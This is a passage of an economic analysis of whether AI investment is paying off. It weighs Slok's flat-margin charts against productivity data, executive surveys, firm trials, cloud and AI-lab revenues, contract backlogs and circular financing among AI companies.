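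Slok's own sector figures show how strong these other forces can be. Health care margins have halved since 2015, and the current wave of AI spending began only after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Whatever caused that decline could easily outweigh an early gain from AI. TechSpot also reported that Comcast, the American cable company, had lost 144,000 broadband customers in a quarter and was planning layoffs so that AI agents could take over customer service. If Comcast saves money that way but keeps losing subscribers, its margin could still fall, and an outsider couldn't tell from the accounts alone how much AI had helped.

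The mix of companies in the 493 also makes the average hard to interpret. The group includes Oracle, Broadcom and AMD, which sell computing power or chips for AI. Their sales should pull the average up, so companies that only use AI may have done slightly worse than "flat" suggests. But the group also includes software companies that AI has hurt, which would probably pull the average down, and Slok himself has warned about distress in software. The August breakdown avoids this problem by covering sectors outside tech, but it can't separate the effects of AI from those of oil prices or a recovering economy.

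Broader data are more favourable than Slok's, though they don't refute him. *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an analysis by Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at US public companies grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.7% from 2010 to 2019. Operating margins rose from about 16% to 18%.

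The Magnificent Seven may account for much of the rise in margins. Pearce weighted the margins by sales, so giant companies have a large effect on the overall figure. If the seven made an eighth of all sales and their margins rose by ten percentage points, that alone would raise the overall figure by 1.25 points. The period he studied also starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so some of the improvement must have other causes.

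Another figure is harder to reconcile with flat margins at the 493. In early November, Slok (2026) wrote in *The Daily Spark* that annual earnings growth for the whole S&P 500 was nearly 40%, while the economy was growing by about 6% before adjusting for inflation. If sales at the 493 also grew by 6% and their margins were flat, their profits grew by about 6%. Assuming the seven began with a third of the index's profits, their profits would have had to more than double for the total to grow by 40%.

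Perhaps they did, or perhaps some of the 493 did much better than the October chart suggests. Chipmakers and oil companies would be obvious candidates, and a good year for either would be very little evidence of whether using AI is profitable.

National productivity figures are also mixed. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew strongly in the second quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and workers' share of that output fell to 52.9%, the lowest since 1947. But output per hour can rise simply because companies have given their workers more equipment. Slok prefers the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of utilization-adjusted total factor productivity, and he sees no boost from AI in it. This measure excludes growth that comes from adding equipment or hours, or from running existing staff and machines harder, and leaves the growth that comes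 from using them better.

That measure suits the question, but economists calculate it as what is left over after estimating everything else, so a small effect can easily get lost. The Kansas City Fed (2026) looked at individual industries instead and found that productivity growth had picked up more since 2022 than before the pandemic, but in fewer industries. Within professional and technical services, the gains were concentrated in computer systems design and miscellaneous professional services. This fits Slok's view that some businesses can adopt AI much faster than others. It also suggests that, if AI is behind the gains, they extend beyond "seven companies".

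### Computers took time as well

The usual reply to Slok is that the gains are coming, but late. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising their work around computers.

A company that adopts a new technology pays first for software, consultants, training and mistakes, and may be less productive for a while. The gains come once it has changed how people work. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity dips and then climbs. Suppose a company spends $60 million on AI and reorganisation in the first year and saves $10 million, then spends $30 million and saves $90 million in the third year. Its first-year accounts show a $50 million loss from a project that nets $60 million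 in the third.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied a division at the digital services company Ricoh that used AI to process insurance claims. Rogelberg reports that Ricoh paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and that the work cost three times as much as having employees do it by hand. The division shrank only from 44 people to 39. Its productivity eventually tripled, but Cappelli said this was "not cheap" and took "a hell of a long time".

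Whether that was a good deal depends on how much work Ricoh had to give the system. The AI fees come to $2.4 million a year. If the only gain was five fewer jobs, Ricoh paid an absurd $480,000 a year for each. But if the threefold gain means output per worker, 39 people were doing work that would once have taken 117. Ricoh would then have avoided 78 jobs at about $31,000 a year each, provided the fees didn't rise with the volume. The system could therefore be a good purchase for a company that is growing fast but a terrible one for a company with a fixed amount of paperwork. Most established companies in the 493 can't increase a department's work almost threefold just because the department has become better at it.

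Ford's experience also suggests that adopting AI has real early costs. It has put AI inspection systems into 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras checking millions of assembly steps. It also hired 350 veteran engineers, partly to train junior staff and partly to reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. These figures measure Ford's investment in AI, which is much easier to count than its savings.

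Executives tend to perceive bigger gains than those measured. A March survey by the Atlanta Fed, summarised by BMO Economics, attributed the gap to revenue that had yet to arrive. The J-curve predicts such a gap, but it would also appear if managers overstated the gains to make their projects look good.

In February, Slok considered whether the J-curve applies to AI and said, "Maybe not." One difference he pointed to is that early computer innovators could charge high prices until rivals caught up, whereas fierce competition among language model developers has pushed prices for users towards zero. This is a reason to doubt that AI sellers will profit as the computer makers did, but it casts little doubt on the gains for users, since cheap AI should help them.

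In his October note, he objected more directly that business depends mostly on judgment. He argued that AI doesn't understand the accountability, trust, culture and unwritten rules that ultimately drive revenue and margins. That may limit what AI can do for a sales director, but it seems less relevant to processing insurance claims or inspecting a car door. A company can improve its margin by cutting the cost of routine work while leaving the judgment to people.

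The J-curve defence fits any disappointing result unless it specifies when the gains should appear. For the debt, that date matters most. If customers' gains take five years to appear, as Slok fears, a server installed in 2026 will be near the end of its useful life by then. Its owner can still earn a return, but only if customers spend those years paying for benefits they can't yet measure. Companies often do that for a year or two with a new technology, but their finance chiefs would have to be very patient to do it for five years at rapidly rising cost.

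### Goldman's more hopeful case

The central forecast of Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is that spending on AI will eventually bring higher productivity and "economywide profits", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Hatzius and Slok could both be right, because Slok's evidence is about what has happened so far.

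"Economywide profits" could also go mostly to the insurers, retailers and hospitals that use AI instead of the data centres' owners.

Meanwhile, AI investment is supporting the economy. Slok estimated in November that it had contributed about 65% of US growth over the previous three quarters, before subtracting imports. GDP counts a data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone ever rents the chips, so this isn't evidence of a payoff. Hatzius expects the boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Goldman also estimates that rising AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to growth in consumer spending over the past year. Some of the sales that kept margins steady at the 493 therefore came from the boom, and those companies may have to show that AI pays just as that support fades.

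Long-term interest rates in developed economies rose by about a percentage point on average during 2026. Hatzius blames the rise partly on government deficits and partly on "AI-linked borrowing", and expects it to reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasts.

Official and academic forecasts of the eventual gain appear much smaller than the builders need. Ma reported in February that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise productivity by a cumulative 1.5% by 2035, and that the Congressional Budget Office expected it to raise output by 1% by 2036. In a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, 1.5% is about $450 billion a year. That would more than cover what the 2026 spending alone requires, but it is only an eighth of Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion.

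These forecasts may be too low. The Congressional Budget Office based its estimate on the AI applications in production at the time, and AI has improved quickly since. Even if the forecasts are right, AI companies' revenue can be much larger than the productivity gain. If a company replaces $100 of clerical work with $90 of AI, the gain is only $10, but the AI seller collects $90 that the company used to pay in wages.

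Trillions of dollars of AI revenue would therefore require a great deal of new output or replaced labour. Hatzius names labour market disruption as one key route to the payoff, and says that it "has negative near-term macroeconomic effects".

Goldman has found some early signs that AI is affecting employment. In US industries outside manufacturing, employment has grown more slowly and unemployment has been higher where a larger share of firms use AI in their regular business. This is only a correlation, and industries that were already weakening may have turned to AI to cut costs. But unlike Slok's charts, Goldman's analysis compares industries that use AI more with industries that use it less. If AI is the cause, companies outside tech are already changing how many people they employ, and revenue per worker at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 outside the Magnificent Seven shouldn't stay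 flat for much longer.

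## Surveys and experiments on firms that use AI

Company accounts can't show how much of a change in profit came from AI, so economists have tried to measure AI's effect by asking managers to estimate it and by comparing firms or workers that use AI more with similar ones that use it less.

### How many firms use AI, and how much they buy

A quarter of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

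The U.S. Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks "in any business function". Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails, so the older figures aren't comparable. About 20% of businesses nationally used AI in May 2026, but only 14% of retailers did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

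Other surveys give very different estimates of AI use. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this figure with a survey of individuals, 41% of whom used generative AI for work. In a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey, 78% of US executives said their firms used AI.

Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. The Census figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the figure rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed could also tick any item on a list that included robotics and older kinds of machine learning.

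These figures are weak evidence of revenue for data centres, because a firm with one $20 subscription counts as a user just as one that spends $50 million does. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US firms, what their firms planned to spend on AI. For 2026, the median was $12,500 at firms with fewer than 500 employees and $300,000 at larger ones. That came to $357 per employee at the smaller firms and $258 at the larger ones.

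If every US private employer spent $300 per employee, the total for roughly 135 million employees would be about $40 billion a year. By the earlier estimate, the AI part of 2026's capital spending alone needs $162 billion a year. Actual spending by employers is surely higher than $40 billion, because a few heavy spenders pull the average far above the median, and about 30% of the larger firms planned to spend more than $1 million. But Slok's phrase "spending heavily on AI" doesn't describe the typical firm.

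Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. Customers can cancel subscriptions within months, but data centre owners have already paid for chips meant to last five or six years.

### What executives say AI has done so far

In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Over the same year, the share of organisations using AI that were scaling it across the business rose from 38% to 44%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June.

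The share of companies reporting a large gain was also flat. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Smaller gains could have grown without changing the 37%, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years.

For a company with a 10% margin, even 5% of profit is only half a percentage point of margin, so McKinsey's results are compatible with flat margins at the 493.

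McKinsey's survey results fit less well with Slok's claim in October that big companies outside tech were pulling back. In the survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment over the next year, and about 20% said running costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI. Companies may have become more cautious between June and October. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, and AI enthusiasts may be more willing to answer its questions.

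Central bank surveys have better samples. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the US, British and German surveys. The Atlanta Fed verifies its respondents' identities and doesn't pay them, which helps keep out impostors.

In a survey described in Bank of England slides, executives reported how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over three years. They chose from five answers, ranging from a large fall to a large rise, and 89% chose no effect. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and calculated an average gain of 0.29%.

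This measure is nearly the same as Slok's inflation-adjusted revenue per worker, and the result agrees with his charts. A company with $200,000 of sales per employee would have gained about $580 per employee in three years. Like Slok's charts, though, the measure leaves out any gain that competition has passed on to customers, as in the example of the two insurers.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment, and separately how much it had changed output per worker. For 2025, the answers on revenue and employment implied a productivity gain of 0.6%. When the same executives estimated the change in output per worker directly, the average gain was 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones.

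Baslandze and colleagues support the view that the missing revenue is only late by noting that executives' revenue and employment forecasts for 2026 imply a gain of about 1.8%, close to the direct estimates for 2025. The match is weak evidence because both figures come from the same executives, and those who overestimate what AI does for their workers would probably overestimate next year's revenue as well.

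### What they expect next

The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3%, which is several times what they have seen so far and more than the 1.5% that the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected by 2035.

A minority of firms account for most of the expected gain. Across the four countries, 60% of executives expect no effect, 25% expect a small gain and 12% expect a large one. If a large gain is counted as 7.5%, the 12% contribute 0.9 percentage points to the average and the 25% contribute about 0.6. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the executives who expect a large gain are right.

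If the American forecast came true across a $30 trillion economy, it would be worth about $700 billion a year. That is several times what the 2026 spending requires, but only about a fifth of Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion.

Executives have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In 2023 they expected use to grow faster than it did, but at the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% were, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. They have been much worse at predicting how AI will affect the size of their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, and 39% expected it to do so in the following year.

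### What controlled comparisons have found

In a randomised trial, researchers assign an AI tool by lottery so that better managers or keener workers don't all end up in the group that uses it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory trials, in which recruits do a set task under controlled conditions, from field trials in real workplaces. A laboratory trial can show convincingly that AI makes people write a report faster, but a field trial is needed to show whether they still work faster with real colleagues, customers and deadlines.

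Some of the largest field trials are in retail. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025) report experiments involving millions of users and products on a cross-border shopping platform. Adding AI raised sales in most of the workflows tested, by up to 16.3%, but had no detectable effect in some. The gain depended on how much AI added to what the platform was already doing. A retailer that sells more without hiring more staff should normally keep some of the extra revenue as profit.

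AI's effect on software developers is harder to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, reported that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in a trial from February to June 2025. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but later judged the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI.

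Some developers refuse to join trials that might require them to work without AI, which probably makes AI look less useful than it is. For example, if half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing, the average saving is 20%. But if everyone in the first group refuses to take part, the trial will find no saving. Developers' refusal to work without AI is also a good sign for companies that sell AI tools, though employers pay for the tools and may value them differently.

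In an experiment reported in *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave 515 young, fast-growing companies access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for their use, and technical training. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, says that a randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

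The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other group and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment but did not want more labour.

Both groups had AI, so the trial measured the value of knowing where to use it. The effect of AI itself could be larger or smaller. The biggest gains were in the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm gained much less than the average. Start-ups can also double their revenue far more easily than established manufacturers can. One participant's revenue rose from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, which would be a very large gain for a new firm but negligible for any company in the S&P 500.

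Economists can't easily run such a trial on thousands of established companies, so they look for something unrelated to how well firms were run that led some of them to adopt AI. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the US to predict each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rate among comparable American firms. A well-managed Spanish manufacturer may be both productive and quick to adopt AI, but its good management can't have caused its American peers to adopt it.

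Aldasoro and colleagues used this method and found that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%. The estimate could still be too high if something else, such as strong demand for a particular product, raised both AI use in America and productivity in Europe.

That 4% is hard to reconcile with what executives report. If the 69% of firms that use AI in the four-country survey had each gained 4%, the average gain would be about 2.8%, nearly ten times the reported 0.29%. Executives may fail to notice gains that build up slowly, or the two studies may count different firms as users. The 4% is easier to reconcile with company accounts, because a 4% gain at a quarter of firms would raise the average by only 1%, and tariffs or a change in fuel prices could easily mask an increase that small.

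Some of the gains may go to firms that Slok's charts leave out. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared US start-ups where generative AI could do more of the work with those where it could do less, before and after ChatGPT's release. The more exposed start-ups cut jobs, mostly junior ones, within two quarters, and then became more productive and grew faster. If companies like these take customers from the 493, AI could be very profitable for its users while margins in the index fall. Data centre owners would earn revenue from the start-ups instead, though start-ups that depend on investors' money are less reliable customers than banks and hospitals.

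### How a faster task can leave profit unchanged

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents who use AI said it had made them more productive, about twice the share who saw any effect on their organisation's profit. A hypothetical company shows how AI can make workers more productive without affecting profit. It has 1,000 office workers who each cost $100,000 a year and spend ten hours of their 40-hour week drafting documents. AI cuts the drafting time in half.

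| What happens | Hours freed per worker each week | Value of the time per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves ten hours of drafting | 5.0 | $12.5m |
| Workers spend two hours checking the drafts | 3.0 | $7.5m |
| They use AI in only 41% of weeks | 1.2 | $3.1m |
| Half of the freed time goes on waiting for approvals | 0.6 | $1.5m |

Where mistakes are expensive, the time spent checking AI's work offsets part of the gain from using it. Reporting on a Deloitte survey of 200 finance chiefs at large companies in *CFOs are bullish on their own companies*, Estrada (2026) noted that finance departments still need experienced staff to validate AI output. Checking time depends on how often the AI is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to spot, so a faster model doesn't necessarily reduce it.

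The 41% in the table comes from research by Dillon and colleagues, cited in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), on more than 7,000 office workers who had an AI assistant built into their software. The average worker used it in 41% of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A trial that measures the gain when workers use AI will overstate the gain to a firm whose workers often don't use it.

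A bottleneck is the slowest step in a process, and it limits the output of the whole process. If clerks draft 60 letters a day and their supervisor can approve only 60, a firm that doubles the clerks' speed still sends out 60. It gains only if it also speeds up approval or moves some clerks to other work. This may be why the case studies in Kim and colleagues' trial were so valuable. McKinsey's respondents who reported large gains were about three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, though successful firms may find it easier to reorganise.

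The company in the table still has 1,000 employees and a $100 million payroll. The $1.5 million becomes profit only if employees use the freed time for something customers will pay for, or if the company avoids hiring about 15 people it would otherwise have needed. The Census working paper found that AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms, and that 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help with tasks that people still do.

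Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, described the same pattern in September (Estrada, 2026, *Fed's Tom Barkin, a former McKinsey CFO*). He said companies were using AI for coding, call centres, compliance paperwork and engineering, but strong earnings and long lists of unfinished technology projects gave them reason to move people to other work instead of laying them off. Many also hadn't worked out how to turn savings on single tasks into a new staffing plan, because a task that AI can do doesn't correspond neatly to one manager's job.

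Layoffs may come later, since companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, as Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs's pattern holds, the savings from layoffs will reach company accounts just as a recession is reducing sales, and they will be as hard to see in profit margins as they are now. Firms looking to cut costs in a recession would also examine their AI bills.

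Finally, the company has to pay for the AI. At $258 per employee, the median for large firms, it would spend $258,000 of the $1.5 million gain. At $1,500 per employee, it would spend all of it. AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves use far more tokens than chatbots, and McKinsey's Michael Chui says companies' token use has risen faster than token prices have fallen. The firms that gained most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

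Data centre owners benefit from a higher AI bill until it exceeds what the customer gains. In this example, sellers could raise their revenue almost sixfold, from $258,000 to $1.5 million, before the company had a clear reason to stop buying. They could earn more than that only if the customer kept more of the original $12.5 million.

### Results from older models

AI has improved so quickly that many of these results describe tools that firms have already replaced. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. METR's finding of a 20% slowdown predates the 2.5% score, and the central banks' surveys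 date from the months just after that score.

An improvement of that size can determine whether using AI saves money. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, and it costs $120 to have an AI attempt it first and a person check the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project costs $608, which is $108 more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs $414, a saving of 17%. The client breaks even at 24%, so a trial of a model just below that level would correctly show no benefit, but the result would be out of date once the next model was released.

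But freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over because they come with a written brief and a finished product that the client can accept or reject. Much of the work inside a large company depends on other people's decisions, and a better model doesn't remove slow approvals or change a staffing plan. AI improved a great deal between McKinsey's mid-2025 and mid-2026 surveys, yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit stayed at about 37%.

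## What the sellers of AI earn, and who pays them

The companies that sell AI can see its effect on their profits, but few of their customers can. Cloud revenue grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than it had for years, and Anthropic's revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. This growth is the best argument for the capital spending, but its strength depends on whether customers can keep paying.

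### Cloud revenue

Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew by 39%. Google Cloud doubled in size, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year | Operating profit | Operating profit a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0bn | 39% | $17.8bn | $11.4bn |
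| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | $11.1bn | $3.6bn |

Microsoft publishes a quarterly growth rate for its Azure cloud but no revenue figure. Azure grew by 40% in the same quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

AWS and Google Cloud together took in about $28.5 billion more than in the third quarter of 2025, or $114 billion at an annual rate. Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend about $420 billion in 2026. If every $100 billion of data centres requires $27 billion of revenue a year, as in the earlier example, that spending would require about $113 billion a year. One year's growth in cloud revenue would therefore roughly match the annual revenue needed to justify one year's building.

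That comparison makes the builders look better than it should in one way, because much of what cloud companies sell is ordinary storage and computing. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's higher running costs would also raise the amount needed each year for the $420 billion from $113 billion to $193 billion. But many of the data centres the companies paid for in 2026 have not opened yet, so they contributed little to the growth.

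Profits grew even faster than sales. Google Cloud kept 36 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, up from 24 cents a year earlier, and AWS kept 39 cents, up from about 35. Depreciation will put downward pressure on these margins as more of the new machines come into use.

Andy Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Bishop reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (2026). That would take its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. He also thinks AWS can pass $1 trillion within five to ten years, for which it would have to grow 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

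There is good evidence that limited supply has held back sales. Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and Jassy told investors that "customers are gobbling it up", according to D'Innocenzio. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Even Slok's own firm, Apollo, published *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), in which a partner who runs one of its investment teams wrote that AI chips were scarce and memory prices were surging.

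### How Meta earns money from AI

Meta uses AI mainly to choose which posts and ads each person sees. If the choices improve, people click on more ads and advertisers bid more for each one. Meta doesn't charge anyone for AI, so its accounts don't show how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI.

Google's search business earns money in much the same way, and Google publishes more detail about it. Clicks on its ads rose by 8% in the third quarter and the price per click rose by 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases give growth of about 12%, the same as the growth in search revenue.

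Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. But search revenue grew no faster than in the previous quarter, when it rose by 17%, according to Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

Meta's capital spending plan for 2026 would need about $38 billion of extra revenue a year under the same $27 billion rule. Meta's sales were about $200 billion in 2025, so AI would have to raise them by almost a fifth and keep them there. They grew by about that much in 2025 alone, but some of that growth would have happened without the new data centres, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much.

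### The $2.1 trillion backlog

Cloud companies also point to their backlog, the value of signed contracts for services they haven't yet delivered. If a customer agrees to buy $30 billion of computing over five years, the cloud company adds $30 billion to its backlog at once and then records about $6 billion of revenue each year.

The investment bank Jefferies put the combined backlog of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle at about $2.1 trillion at the end of March 2026, up 184% in a year, according to ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026). The total has grown since, and Amazon alone had $578 billion by the end of September, according to its October call with analysts. Capital Brief reported that Google Cloud's backlog rose from $155 billion in September 2025 to more than $460 billion in March 2026, nearly doubling in the last three months of that period.

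A backlog that doubles in three months is more likely to come from a few enormous contracts than from thousands of ordinary ones. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. The two commitments come to more than a quarter of Jefferies's total, and both depend on OpenAI, which was spending far more than it earned.

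Some of the other customers are also hyperscalers. Meta signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Google in 2025, and both Meta and Oracle have since signed agreements with AWS. Meta can pay, but its advertising revenue funds its purchases from Google, so an analyst adding up demand across the industry shouldn't count the two as separate sources of money.

If the customer in the example failed after two years, $18 billion of the backlog would disappear. The cloud company would still own the chips and could rent them to somebody else, but if rents had fallen by 40% by then, it would collect $10.8 billion over the remaining three years instead of $18 billion. The backlog therefore protects the cloud company least in a glut of computing power, which would lower rents and put the labs under financial pressure at the same time.

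Cloud companies have also made long-term commitments to meet this demand. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031, according to Rijo. Suppliers and landlords will expect payment even if the AI labs don't pay the cloud companies.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. Few companies of that size have grown as fast.

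Anthropic's growth has slowed, though. Its revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising by 144% from the first to the second. These rates imply that it added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) links the slowdown to a July peak in spending by the heaviest corporate buyers of AI.

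Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), which has little to do with whether selling AI is profitable.

The filing also discloses about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet them. That is plausible for a company whose revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but a long pause in growth would make the commitments hard to meet.

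Anthropic also depends on a small number of customers. Two unnamed customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to its prospectus. The research firm YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers accounted for 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier.

OpenAI is private and doesn't file quarterly accounts. Fortune wrote in December that its revenue growth rate was "reportedly stagnating". In late July it cut the price of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, by up to 80%, three days before the Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of a strong rival model that anyone could run. OpenAI signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars before that price war, so its revenue matters more to the backlog than Anthropic's does, but outsiders know less about it.

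### Cash coming in and going out

Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash in the third quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. (By coincidence, its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was also $42.4 billion, but negative.)

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026 and minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the latest twelve months, $37.6 billion more than in the twelve months before. But its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for every extra dollar its operations generated.

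Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter (Fierce Network, *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*, 2026) and fell to minus $9.1 billion in the third.

The return on the money already invested is more informative than negative cash flow, which can't show on its own that the investment is a bad one. Goldman Sachs calculated in September that the five hyperscalers' return on invested capital had fallen from 40% to 25%, the lowest in data going back to 2016.

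A 25% return is still excellent, but it averages old investments with new ones. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year on $100 billion of capital, then invests another $100 billion and earns $50 billion in all. Its average return has fallen from 40% to 25%, and the new money is earning only 10%, barely above a 9% cost of capital. Goldman's figures show that the new money has so far earned less than the old, but they don't show how much the newest data centres earn, and some of the new capital is in buildings that haven't opened.

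### Counting the same dollar twice

When an insurer pays a lab for AI, the lab uses part of the money to rent chips from a cloud company, which uses part of the rent to buy chips. Each seller correctly records the payment it receives as revenue.

| What happens | Who records the revenue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer pays for AI | The lab | $1.00 |
| The lab rents computing power | The cloud company | $0.60 |
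| The cloud company buys chips | The chipmaker | $0.40 |
| Total recorded | | $2.00 |

The industry has recorded $2.00 of sales, but only $1.00 came from a customer outside it. An analyst who adds Anthropic's revenue to AWS's would count some of the same money twice. The 60 cents is the relevant figure for the owner of the data centre.

The cloud company and the chipmaker can also report revenue without the insurer. Suppose the cloud company buys $1.00 of new shares in the lab, and the lab spends 60 cents on computing from that company. The cloud company reports 60 cents of revenue and the chipmaker reports 40 cents, though no user of AI has paid anything. If the chipmaker then invests its profit in the lab, the lab can spend that money on computing too. This circular financing is legal, and suppliers in many industries help their customers buy, but the revenue lasts only as long as investors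 keep putting money in.

Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells access to its models. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mostly from its Anthropic stake, and its net income was $62.6 billion. Alphabet's net income that quarter was $112.1 billion, nearly three times its operating income, even though its free cash flow was negative. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. Gains on shareholdings like these come from higher valuations and can't pay for a data centre unless the owner sells some of the shares.

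Less of Anthropic's spending is circular in this sense than critics often suggest. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its revenue, so customers covered roughly 97% of its operating costs. Investors no longer had to pay much of the cost of running its models. They may still have to help pay for the $895 billion of commitments, and OpenAI's position is probably weaker.

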